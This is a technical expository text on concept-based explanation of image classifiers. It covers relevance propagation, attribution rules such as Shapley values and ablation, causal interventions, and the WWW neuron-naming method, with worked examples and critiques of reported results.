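R_(i←j)(x | θ) = (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j(x | θ)

Here x is the image and θ is the set of conditions. The mask m_j is 1 if unit j meets the condition for its layer and 0 otherwise. Starting from the logit of one class is a condition on the output layer. Conditions in different layers combine like "and", so a map for "dog" and "fur" shows where fur counted towards "dog". Several neurons selected in the same layer combine like "or".

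The sum of a neuron's relevance map is its contribution to the class. Researchers can also sum over one part of the image to find which neurons mattered there. Achtibat and colleagues use this to colour each region of a photograph by its most relevant neurons. For the Northern Flicker, a "red spot" neuron was among the most relevant on the head, as expected. It also ranked second in the tail, where the network had detected a red stripe.

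Masking can also show which lower-layer neurons a neuron draws on. In a photograph of a bee-eater, the relevance of a neuron for "animal on branch" went mainly to lower-layer neurons for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

To check that these contributions matter to the output, the researchers ranked the 512 neurons in a late layer of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, by relevance for each of 250 images. They switched the neurons off one by one. Switching off the 20 most relevant neurons removed 95 per cent of the network's initial confidence on average. When they started with the least relevant neurons, the network kept at least 15 per cent of its confidence until about 508 were off.

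Relevance is spread across many neurons. On average, the top 100 neurons are needed to account for 95 per cent of the relevance in favour of the class, but the explanations in the paper typically show about five. In one explanation, for a tabby cat, the top neuron had only 5.8 per cent of the total relevance, so a display of about five neurons leaves out most of it.

### Choosing example images by relevance

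A relevance map locates a concept, but the user still has to work out what the concept is. Users usually look at the images that most activate the corresponding neuron. Achtibat and colleagues instead propose Relevance Maximization, which selects the images in which the neuron is most relevant to a class.

A neuron can have high activation without high relevance, because later layers combine neurons. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a_1 − a_2). An image with a_1 = 5 and a_2 = 6 gives 0, so neither neuron receives any relevance from this unit. An image with a_1 = 3 and a_2 = 1 gives 2. If the unit's relevance is also 2, the first neuron receives 3 and the second receives −1. Ranking by activation would make the image with a_1 = 5 the better example of the first neuron, even though the neuron's activation had no effect on the unit's output for that image.

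One neuron in VGG-16 activates most strongly for brightly coloured cars, and also for bananas and artichokes, but it is most relevant to the classes "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", whose pictures are mostly grey. The network apparently uses this neuron's response to coarse patterns to recognise reptile scales. The neuron ranked second in its layer, with 5.1 per cent of the relevance, on the image where it was most relevant, an alligator, but 27th, with 0.8 per cent, on the image that activated it most, an ambulance.

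Relevant images are better examples only for some purposes. They show how the network used the neuron, but they tend to be images that the network classified confidently, because relevance starts from the logit. Someone who named this neuron "reptile scales" would fail to predict its response to ambulances. The researchers say it is difficult to measure which examples explain a neuron better, and they suggest looking at both kinds.

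### Keys and buttons

If two neurons respond to the same things, it is tempting to treat them as duplicates. Achtibat and colleagues grouped the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 by the similarity of their activation maps, and found a cluster that responds to keys and buttons. They examined four of its neurons on a photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop. All four were active on the buttons or keys, in partly the same places, but their relevance differed:

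| Neuron | Shown in its example images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | Little or none | Little or none |

Neuron 446 turned out to matter for "typewriter keyboard" instead.

Activation maps cannot show this opposition, because activations are never negative after ReLU. An ordinary heatmap can also hide it, because evidence for and against a class cancels out on the same keys. The finding is plausible, since the network has to distinguish these classes. However, the paper illustrates it with only one photograph per class and reports no test of switching these four neurons off, so the signs depend on the propagation rule.

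### A watermark on a safe

In another case, the researchers did switch neurons off. A VGG-16 had classified a photograph as "safe", and the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, over a watermark. Summing relevance within the band picked out several neurons, including neuron 361. The images that activate this neuron most show thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, but the images in which it is most relevant mostly contain written characters.

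The researchers then looked for other classes in which neuron 361 had high relevance. Many photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, some hard to see. The network had learned to use the lettering as evidence for all these classes. But it also used neuron 361 to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, which are legitimate features. Deleting the neuron could make the network worse at recognising pumas, so the researchers suggest correcting the network only for the affected classes.

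To test how far the decision depended on the watermark, the researchers switched off the 20 neurons with the most relevance in the band, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark neurons had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. The result was different for a photograph of a man in the sea, which the network had classified as "swimming trunks". The most relevant neurons responded to his upper body, skin and hair and to the water, and none seemed to respond to the trunks. When they switched off the neurons for bare skin, confidence fell quickly. High relevance had identified a suspicious feature in both photographs, but the researchers had to switch off neurons to learn that only one of the decisions depended on such a feature.

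Both results come from single photographs. The researchers ran a larger test on a network that classifies skin lesions, in which a neuron for colourful plasters was highly relevant. They took activations from a picture with a plaster and inserted them into the network's processing of 160 pictures without one, which raised the average score for a benign type of mole. In 25 other pictures, they replaced the plaster's activations with those of plain skin, and that score fell.

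### Objections and later versions

Concept Relevance Propagation provides example images, which can be hard to interpret, and many users would prefer words. For a photograph classified as "koala", several of the most relevant neurons pointed to the face, but the researchers could not tell whether these neurons detected fur, eyes or both. They propose adding methods that name the concepts. For a user study, they used the captioning system MILAN to generate labels for the example images and edited the labels where necessary.

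The method also treats each neuron as one concept, although some neurons have several meanings, such as the one that responds to both cars and reptile scales. Achtibat and colleagues reply that a condition can include several neurons, so users can treat a group as one concept. But users then need a good way to form groups. Grouping neurons by similar activations would have merged the keyboard neurons, whose contributions to "laptop" have opposite signs and would partly cancel.

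The objection that the results depend on the propagation rule is harder to answer. When z_j is close to zero, the proportional rule produces enormous shares, and in deep networks its maps become noisy. Researchers therefore use variants such as the ε-rule, which adds a small number to the denominator to stabilise it, and the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative contributions and divides all the relevance among the positive ones. In the last layer of the toy classifier, the z⁺-rule would give the red breast neuron 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, the beak neuron 0.5 and the branch neuron 0. The total is still 2, but the result no longer shows that the branch lowered the logit.

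Achtibat and colleagues follow established practice by using the ε-rule in the final dense layers and the z⁺-rule in all convolutional layers except the first. With this combination, a neuron in the last convolutional layer can count against a class, as in the keyboard example. But a feature that suppresses a neuron in a lower layer, like those Hesse and colleagues found, receives no relevance from that neuron.

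Dreyer and colleagues compared the rules on two segmentation networks (UNet and DeepLabV3+), which assign a class to every pixel, and two object detectors. For 100 predictions, they switched off neurons in order of their score and measured how much the output fell. A higher number in this table means a faster or larger fall:

| Score used to rank neurons | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
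| z⁺-rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| γ-rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| ε-rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

The γ-rule keeps negative contributions but gives extra weight to positive ones. All three rules beat activation on every network, which is good evidence that relevance is closer than activation to what the network uses. No rule was best everywhere. The ε-rule did best on both detectors, but its scores varied at least twice as much as the z⁺-rule's between predictions of the same class. Dreyer and colleagues consider the γ-rule a good compromise in most cases. A user shown "fur: 12 per cent" would get a different number under another rule.

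Using L-CRP, their version of the method, the researchers also found that neurons for dogs were relevant when YOLOv6 detected frisbees. In one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee after they edited out the dog. Switching off the dog neurons lowered the frisbee logit by about 6 per cent in pictures with a dog and made no significant difference in pictures without one, so the missed frisbee may be an extreme case. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute whose researchers developed the original method, lists an extension called Reveal to Revise, which uses the method to find and correct such biases.

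A neuron can also appear relevant by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) adds statistical tests to guard against this. The procedure arranges a layer's neurons in a tree, with similar ones together, and tests groups from the whole layer down to single neurons. It keeps a group only if the group's relevance scores carry information about the true answer that the rest of the layer lacks.

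The researchers tried the procedure on a simulated network that used eight informative neurons and eight "shortcut" neurons with no information about the answer. Given enough data, the tests found the informative neurons. When the researchers instead picked the eight neurons with the highest relevance, about half were shortcuts. This ranking correctly explains the network, because the network does use the shortcuts. It would mislead only someone who took high relevance as evidence that a feature predicts the class. So far the researchers have applied the tests only to networks that read DNA sequences. In one of these, the tests selected 112 of the 352 neurons.

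## What it means for a concept to contribute to or cause a decision

Relevance propagation is one way to assign contributions. Other rules divide the score differently or measure something else. Most of these rules agree in the last layer of the toy bird classifier, but they can disagree completely in deeper layers. None of them alone shows that a concept caused the decision.

### Four rules for assigning contributions

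Suppose a layer has n neurons with activations a_1 to a_n, and f stands for the rest of the network, which turns these activations into the logit for one class. Gradient times activation multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the logit rises with it:

G_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k

The gradient alone measures how sensitive the logit is to a neuron, not how much the neuron contributed to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. The first is $100,000 and grows by a factor of 1.05, and the second is $1,000 and grows tenfold. An extra dollar would earn more in the second, but the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000.

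Single ablation sets one neuron to zero, leaves the others alone, and records how far the logit falls:

A_k = f(a) − f(a with a_k = 0)

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order approximation of this fall. The method extends the slope at the current activation in a straight line down to zero. It needs only one backward pass for all neurons, while ablation needs a separate run for each. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times activation gives the same numbers as the ε-rule of relevance propagation in networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs.

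The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Set all the neurons to zero and restore them one at a time. The rise in the logit when neuron k returns may depend on which neurons came back before it, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

φ_k = (1/n!) Σ_orders [f(S ∪ {k}) − f(S)]

Here S is the set of neurons restored before k, and f(S) is the logit with only those neurons on. The values always add up to the difference between the actual logit and the logit with every neuron at zero. Calculating them exactly for 512 neurons would require the logit for 2^512 combinations, so methods such as WWW approximate them.

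*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, a fast approximation to Shapley values. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network in a single sweep. Such approximations can be inaccurate. For example, if the output is the smaller of two activations, exact Shapley values split it evenly between them, but DeepLIFT's basic rule gives all of it to the smaller one. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule to deal with this.

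The Sobol index measures variation. Multiply each activation by its own random number m_k between 0 and 1, and see how much the logit varies:

T_k = E[Var(f | all multipliers except m_k)] / Var(f)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only neuron k's multiplier can change. CRAFT, a method that factorises activations into concepts, ranks its concepts by this index, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) note in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. The index includes the effects a neuron has only in combination with others, and it is never negative.

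In the toy classifier, the pooled activations are 1, 0.5 and 2, and the weights for "robin" are 3, 2 and −1. The gradient for the red breast neuron is its weight, 3, and its activation is 1, so gradient times activation is 3. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the logit from 2 to −1, also a difference of 3. The Shapley value is 3 as well, because the logit is a sum and the order in which neurons are restored doesn't matter. With zero as the baseline, all three rules reduce to weight times activation whenever the logit is linear.

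The Sobol indices for the same neurons are in the ratio 9:1:4, the squares of those contributions. The branch neuron therefore accounts for 0.29 of the variance, but a reader can't tell from that number that the branch counted against "robin".

### Where the rules part

Suppose two neurons, a and b, both have activation 1 and are combined in one of two ways. The function min(1, a + b) reaches its maximum of 1 when either neuron is fully active. A network can compute this function with a single ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and Shrikumar and colleagues use this case to show how ablation and gradients can miss a feature. The product a × b is positive only if both neurons are active.

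| Rule | Toy logit (breast, beak, branch) | min(1, a + b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 3, 1, −2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Single ablation | 3, 1, −2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | 3, 1, −2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Sobol index | 0.64, 0.07, 0.29 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.57, 0.57 |

For min(1, a + b), switching off either neuron leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives both of them 0. The gradient is also 0, because the sum is already above 1. The Shapley calculation credits the whole output to whichever neuron is switched back on first. Each neuron is first in half of the orders, so each gets an average of one half. For a × b, switching off either neuron reduces the output to 0, so ablation gives each the full 1. The Shapley calculation now credits the whole output to whichever neuron is switched back on last, and the average is again one half.

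Gradient and ablation agree on both functions only because of the activations chosen. If both neurons had activations of 0.6, the gradient of min(1, a + b) would still be 0, but switching one neuron off would lower the output from 1 to 0.6.

No rule that assigns one number to each neuron can give the right answer every time, because neurons have some effects only in combination. For a × b, removing either neuron lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. To match the single removals, the two contributions must each be 1, but they then add up to 2, which is wrong for the joint removal. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied predicts the effect of every possible removal unless the model behaves linearly. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes fourteen methods as different ways of allocating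 such interaction effects.

The two functions also match two meanings of "cause". Each neuron is sufficient but not necessary for the full output in min(1, a + b), and necessary but not sufficient in a × b. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that guesses people's jobs. A link between lab coats and "doctor" could mean that everyone classified as a doctor wears a lab coat, or that everyone in a lab coat is classified as a doctor. Each neuron's Shapley value is one half in both functions, and the Sobol indices are nearly the same. Ablation distinguishes the functions, but when the output is 1, its scores add up to 0 for min(1, a + b) and 2 for a × b.

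How much this matters in practice depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods agreed on a shallow network that judges the sentiment of film reviews, but disagreed on a network that reads handwritten digits. When they deleted pixels from a picture of a zero, following the ranking from single ablations changed the output faster at first. After about 20 pixels, the ranking from Integrated Gradients had the greater effect, probably because many white pixels were redundant and only removing them together mattered. On the much larger Inception V3, the gradient-based methods were poor even at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

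Fel and colleagues proved that, in the last layer, ablation and gradient times activation both rank concepts perfectly in tests that delete concepts one by one. But the proof covers only how the last layer uses its inputs, and most of the network's computation happens in earlier layers.

### Changing a neuron, a region or the scene

Researchers use the word "causal" for interventions on three different things: a neuron inside the network, a region of the image, and something in the scene that the image depicts. With a robin's beak, for example, they could set the beak neuron to zero, cover the beak with a grey square, or make a picture of the same robin without a beak.

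If the logit falls after someone sets the beak neuron to zero, the layers above depended on that neuron. The fall is not evidence that the neuron detects beaks, because it could happen whatever the neuron detects. The size of the fall depends on the replacement value. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero unprincipled unless the unit is normally at zero, as the entries of a sparse autoencoder are. A common alternative is the neuron's average over many pictures. If the average for the branch neuron were 2, its contribution to the toy logit would be 0 instead of −2, because its value in the photograph would be no higher than usual. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide first what they want to measure differences against.

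An average can also be a combination of activations that the network never produces. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, but whose average is the circle's centre. Any large enough change to a network's activations can also disturb it, whatever the direction. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026), a study of how models recognise artistic style, accounts for this by subtracting a concept direction from a model's activations and comparing the effect with that of ten random directions of the same size.

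Redundancy is harder to deal with. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and min(1, a + b) is an example. In a related case, one component suppresses a backup that takes over if that component is removed.

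Mueller proposes injecting activation as well as removing it. If neurons a and b both start at 0, raising either one to 1 brings min(1, a + b) to its full value, which reveals the cause that ablation missed. Mueller writes mainly about language models, and concedes that several causes of one effect in a neural network usually add up, so each still has a measurable effect. Exact redundancy may therefore be uncommon, but partial redundancy still makes ablation scores too low.

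Covering a region of the image tests the whole network instead of only its upper layers. If the logit falls, something in that region mattered, but the test does not identify what. The result also depends on the size of the cover. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only when the grey patches were large. A grey square also adds a new object to the picture. The network may not have been trained on any image of a robin with a grey square on its face, and the square itself may raise or lower the logit.

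*Inference Dynamics* (2026) also finds that classifiers keep using visual cues after their removal. It tracks, layer by layer, whether researchers can still cancel a cue's effect by changing the positions that correspond to its place in the image. A researcher who blanked out the beak's cells in a late layer and saw no change therefore could not conclude that the beak had been irrelevant.

Changing the scene comes closest to what people usually mean by "because of the beak", which is that the classifier's output would have been different if the robin had had no beak. Photographs don't come in pairs with and without the beak, so researchers use artificial scenes, such as the computer-drawn FunnyBirds, or edit photographs. *OCCAM* (2026) removes one concept at a time from an image and treats the change in the class scores as that concept's causal influence, without access to the network's interior.

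*LINE* (2026) uses a generative model to remove only the object a neuron's name refers to. When it removed a volcano from one scene and a steam train from another, the activations of the corresponding ResNet-50 neurons dropped almost to zero. These results support the names, but the researchers measured activations, not the classifier's decision. Sometimes the generator fails to remove the object or leaves artefacts, and then it is unclear whether the name or the edit is at fault.

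Concepts that occur together are a problem for all three interventions. If every robin in the training photographs has both a red breast and a thin beak, one neuron may respond to both, and switching it off removes both. A generator trained on the same photographs may likewise change the breast when asked to change the beak. Even an edit that removes the beak and changes nothing else produces an unnatural picture, since real robins have beaks.

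### From a high contribution to "because"

Suppose an explanation lists a neuron named "beak" with a high contribution to "robin", and a reader concludes that the network answered "robin" because of the beak. The conclusion needs at least five premises:

1. *The beak activated the neuron in this photograph.* A thorn of similar shape might have activated it instead.
2. *The contribution is close to the effect of changing the neuron.* In the last layer, with zero as the baseline, it is exactly that effect. In earlier layers, saturation can make a neuron's score far too low, and the propagation rule can change its sign.
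3. *The effect favours "robin" over the other classes.* The class with the highest logit wins, so only differences between logits count. If the beak neuron has the same weight for every bird, it raises all their logits equally. It might then help explain why the network did not answer "school bus", but not why it preferred "robin" to "sparrow".
4. *Without the beak, the output would have changed.* The output may depend on the neuron, and the neuron on the beak, without the output depending on the beak.
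5. *The explanation leaves out nothing that mattered as much.* A neuron with zero activation gets a contribution of zero under a zero baseline, so a missing branch never appears on the list.

The fourth premise has a gap because dependence does not always carry over from one link in a causal chain to the next. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, the beak in an image might activate a classifier's beak neuron and also suppress a neuron for round heads. Removing the beak would deactivate the beak neuron but stop the suppression of the round-head neuron, so the logit might not change. Mueller expects dependence to carry over from link to link in a neural network only where all the information has to pass through a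 single bottleneck, and one neuron among hundreds is rarely such a bottleneck.

Hesse and colleagues found that the heatmap for a malignant skin lesion showed strong negative evidence only after they added the coloured patch to the image. The original heatmap did not show that the patch's absence had mattered.

Each intervention tests only part of this argument. Switching off the neuron tests the second premise and, if the researcher records every logit, the third. Editing the picture while recording the neuron tests the first. Editing the picture while recording the classifier's answer tests the fourth directly, and doesn't require finding a neuron. A joint explanation whose contributions are calculated by a rule usually hasn't been tested in any of these ways, so it supports at most the claim that the upper layers used the neuron.

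### Grey hair and the age classifier

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) explains two ResNet-50 classifiers by changing the images themselves. Both were trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. One classifies people as young or not, and the other as attractive or not. An image generator called StarGAN redraws each face with different attributes, and a causal model specifies how the attributes affect one another, for example that age affects hair colour.

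Their score is the probability of sufficiency, the chance that imposing a concept is enough to change the classifier's answer. For grey hair and the age classifier, it is

PS = P(ŷ_do(grey hair) = old | ŷ = young, no grey hair)

The classifier's answer is ŷ, and "do" means that someone imposes grey hair regardless of the person's age. The condition after the bar restricts the calculation to people without grey hair whom the classifier originally labelled young.

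Grey hair scored 0.318, so it changed the classification from "young" to "old" for about a third of these faces. Glasses scored only 0.002, and removing make-up scored 0.000. Making the person old scored 0.972. The score for grey hair was 0.580 among men and 0.181 among women, a difference that an average over everyone would have hidden. The researchers also ran Grad-CAM on two of the faces, and it highlighted a man's chin and the area around a woman's eyes, but grey hair was enough to make the classifier classify the man as old.

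The causal model matters when changing one concept also changes others. The classifier still labelled one woman young after StarGAN had aged her face, unless she also had grey hair or glasses. Under the causal model, ageing had about a 12 per cent chance of giving her either, and her probability of sufficiency was 0.121. If ageing had no effect on hair or glasses, the probability of sufficiency would be 0.

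Bjøru and colleagues compared their scores with TCAV, which measures whether a small step along a concept direction raises a class's logit. For the attractiveness classifier, adding arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV score of any concept, 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. But adding arched eyebrows to pictures of young people whom the classifier had judged unattractive changed its answer for only 3.4 per cent of the women and 0.3 per cent of the men. Removing them changed it for 8.5 per cent of women and 21.4 per cent of men.

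The disagreement is partly a matter of definition, because TCAV fully counts a small step in the right direction even if a realistic change would never reach the decision boundary. That does not explain why removing the eyebrows worked better than adding them. The researchers suspect that the TCAV direction also captured other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows.

Their own numbers depend on StarGAN changing only what it should, which they checked mainly by looking at pictures. They acknowledge that the grey-haired faces were of poorer quality and that this may have contributed to the result. StarGAN also treats age as either young or old, so it may slightly age a very young face even when told to keep age unchanged. It was trained on the same photographs as the classifier and could have learned the same accidental correlations. The causal graph came partly from the data and partly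 from a language model, which chose the direction of the arrows. The 0.318 is therefore a solid result for StarGAN's pictures but a more tentative one for people with grey hair.

### Four crops that make a basketball

A different test checks whether the examples in an explanation are together enough to make the network predict the class. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, begin with 500 images that a ResNet-50 assigns to a class. They use DeepLIFT to weight the activations in the last convolutional layer by how much each position supports the class, and factorise the result into four concepts. They then cut the training images into 11.5 million crops and find the crop that best matches each concept. They stack the four crops into one picture and run it through the network.

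The network assigned the new picture to the original class for 99.6 per cent of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Many of those crops could have produced the class by themselves, so the researchers repeated the test without any crop that the network already assigned to the class. The network still assigned the new picture to the original class for 91.1 per cent of classes. For "basketball", it had labelled the four crops "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar", but it labelled the stacked crops "basketball" with a confidence of 0.96. With only two of them, a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, its confidence was still 0.87, which suggests that it relies too much on the setting.

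The high success rate is less surprising given that the network only averages and adds after this layer. Stacking the crops roughly averages their activations, and the researchers chose the crops to match patterns that raise the logit for the class. The test did not work in two early layers, where much more processing follows. Success also shows only that the four crops are sufficient together, not that any of them is necessary or that the network used them in a particular photograph of a basketball game. The test also does not check the names a viewer gives the crops. Herdt and Otero Baguer point out that a crop of a dog's head could stand for the whole head or only for the nose or eyes.

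One of the failures shows that concepts can support a class without distinguishing it from a similar one. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input gave the four crops for "Alaskan malamute" a confidence of 0.26 for that breed and 0.42 for "Siberian husky". The concepts supported both breeds. The researchers then looked for concepts that separate the two, and the new crops reached 0.81 for "malamute", with three of the four new concepts showing grass.

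To check whether grass affected the decision, they pasted a patch of it into the corner of 128 images that the network had classified as huskies. Average confidence in "husky" fell from 0.165 to 0.117, and confidence in "malamute" rose from 0.080 to 0.100. A black patch in the same place lowered both, to 0.143 and 0.071. The grass therefore had an effect beyond covering part of the picture, but average confidence remained higher for "husky" than for "malamute".

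## WWW, a framework that joins names, regions and contributions

Herdt and Otero Baguer's four crops had no names. WWW, which Ahn and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in 2024, attaches words to neurons and then uses those neurons to explain individual photographs. It works on a trained classifier without changing its weights.

The paper's main example is a photograph that a ResNet-50 correctly classified as "tench", a freshwater fish. The explanation lists the most important neurons in the last hidden layer. Each neuron comes with a name, example pictures and a coloured region in the photograph, and a heatmap combines the regions. A second explanation lists the neurons that usually matter for the class "tench". Neuron 30, which WWW names "tench", comes first in both. Neuron 1246 is second for the photograph and third for the class. Neuron 1480 is third for the photograph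 but does not appear in the class explanation.

Telling a user that a tench neuron was active adds little to the answer "tench". The user cannot tell from the name whether the neuron responds to scales, fins or the outline of the fish. Ahn and colleagues count it in WWW's favour when the neuron that matters most for a class has the same name as the class.

### Choosing the words

To name a neuron, WWW runs a large collection of images through the classifier and takes the 40 that activate the neuron most strongly. CLIP turns these images into vectors, along with every word in a vocabulary. Each word goes into a short phrase, such as "a photo of a robin". The word's score is the phrase's average similarity to the 40 images, minus the average similarity of the bare template "a photo of":

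s_j = (1/n) Σ_o [cos(v_o, t_j) − cos(v_o, t_tem)]

Here v_o is the vector for image o, n is 40, t_j is the vector for the phrase with word j, and t_tem is the vector for the bare template. The neuron's major concepts are all the words that score above 0.95 times the highest score. To find minor concepts, WWW repeats the procedure with the 40 image crops that activate the neuron most and lowers the factor to 0.90.

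The bare template is the same for every word, so subtracting its similarity lowers all of a neuron's scores by the same amount. This cannot change which word comes first, but it can change how many others pass the threshold. Suppose the average similarities are 0.30 for "robin", 0.29 for "thrush" and 0.27 for "bird". Without the subtraction, the threshold is 0.285, and WWW would keep both "robin" and "thrush". If the bare template has a similarity of 0.20, the scores become 0.10, 0.09 and 0.07, the threshold becomes 0.095, and only "robin" is left.

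Ahn and colleagues tested each component on a ResNet-50 with a vocabulary of 80,000 nouns. The table gives the F1-score and the similarity between the chosen words and the correct label, measured with MPNet, a language model that WWW does not use for naming.

| Version | F1-score | MPNet similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.327 | 0.612 |
| Word in a template | 0.336 | 0.608 |
| Word in a template, minus the bare template | 0.420 | 0.695 |

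The template alone made almost no difference, but the subtraction made a large one. Ahn and colleagues say that the subtraction lets WWW find more distinct and accurate concepts. But in their formula, the subtraction doesn't change the order of the words, so the gain can only come from keeping a different number of them. According to the supplement, the full method did not have the best hit rate, which is roughly how often the chosen words include a correct one. One would expect this if the subtraction shortens the lists.

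Some lists still contain odd entries. For a vision transformer's "pickup truck" output, WWW chose "pickup", "crystal pickup" and "hot rod". A crystal pickup is part of a record player, so CLIP was probably responding to the shared word.

### How good are the names?

Hidden neurons have no known correct names to check against, so Ahn and colleagues tested WWW on the output layer of a ResNet-50, where each of the 1,000 neurons is the logit for one ImageNet class and the correct name is the class label. The images came from ImageNet's validation set, and the candidate names were 80,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. WWW had an F1-score of 0.420 and a hit rate of 0.645, compared with 0.365 and 0.456 for CLIP-Dissect.

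WWW has a higher hit rate than CLIP-Dissect partly because it can give several names, while CLIP-Dissect gives only one. The F1-score corrects for this by penalising wrong extra names. For example, WWW named the "magpie" output of a vision transformer "magpie" and "American magpie". If only the exact label counts as correct, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the F1-score is 0.67.

WWW may also have benefited from its settings. Its F1-score was highest with a threshold factor of about 0.95, and was higher with an intermediate number of images per neuron than with 1 or 80. The researchers measured both effects on the same network, images and vocabulary as in the comparison. They ran CLIP-Dissect from its published code and changed only the network.

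They then kept WWW's settings for a different network, a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes from the Places365 collection. This is a fairer test, and WWW did less well:

| Vocabulary | Method | F1-score | Hit rate | MPNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365's own 365 labels | CLIP-Dissect | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.869 |
| | WWW | 0.636 | 0.660 | 0.820 |
| Broden (1,200 concepts) | CLIP-Dissect | 0.110 | 0.329 | 0.468 |
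| | WWW | 0.224 | 0.255 | 0.642 |
| WordNet (80,000 nouns) | CLIP-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.511 |
| | WWW | 0.111 | 0.142 | 0.500 |

When the vocabulary consisted of the network's own labels, CLIP-Dissect scored higher than WWW on every measure. Extra words on WWW's lists cannot fully explain this, because its hit rate was also lower. With WordNet, the two methods' F1-scores differed by 0.007, less than the standard error of either score. WWW had a clear lead only with Broden, though CLIP-Dissect still had the higher hit rate there.

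Sannomiya and Hotta repeated the ResNet-50 test in *Accuracy Improvement of Neuron Concept Discovery Using CLIP with Grad-CAM-Based Attention Regions*. With WordNet as the vocabulary, WWW's F1-score was 0.426, nearly the same as in the original test. It was 0.775 with ImageNet's own labels and only 0.066 with Broden. Broden probably has no word for most of the classes, and WWW still names a neuron when the right word is missing, because its threshold is relative to the best available score.

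Sannomiya and Hotta also criticise WWW for cropping each image to the centre, which may contain objects unrelated to the class. When they cropped around the brightest point of a Grad-CAM heatmap instead, the F1-score with WordNet rose to 0.458. Using a different similarity measure made almost no difference to the score.

### Names for hidden neurons

WWW's explanations of photographs use hidden neurons, and a method that does well on the output layer may not do well on them. Training forces each output neuron to represent one intended meaning, whereas a hidden neuron may have several meanings, or one that no noun describes.

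Ji and colleagues point out that scores from the output layer cannot show whether the names of hidden neurons are accurate. They tested the names with generated pictures, using a vocabulary of 3,000 common words. In the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, pictures generated from WWW's names strongly activated the neuron about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. On the Places365 network, the rates were 47 and 57 per cent. With the same vocabulary, the two methods performed almost equally well in ResNet-50's output layer.

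This test has its own bias toward names that are too narrow. But it is the more relevant one for WWW's explanations, and its results provide no evidence that WWW names hidden neurons better than CLIP-Dissect does.

The supplement covers earlier layers, where neurons tend to respond to textures and colours. Some of WWW's names for them are apt, such as "window screen" and "netting". Others, such as "random sample", "home page" and "uniformity", would not help anyone predict when the neuron fires. A vocabulary of nouns is poorly suited to these neurons. WWW named one of them "starches, ambrosia", while MILAN described it as "vertical lines".

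Kuroki and Yamasaki object to matching concepts with single neurons. When they looked up concepts in a ResNet-50, each concept had several candidate neurons, and the neuron with the highest similarity score was not always the best match. The best match also varied from image to image. They concluded that a single activation map is not enough to represent a concept.

### A contribution without a sign

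WWW scores each neuron's contribution to the output f for a photograph x as follows:

w_k(x) = |f(x) − f(x with a_k = 0)| = |a_k · ∂f/∂a_k|

The middle expression is single ablation and the right one is gradient times activation, both in absolute value. They are exactly equal for the logit and the last hidden layer, but only approximately equal in general.

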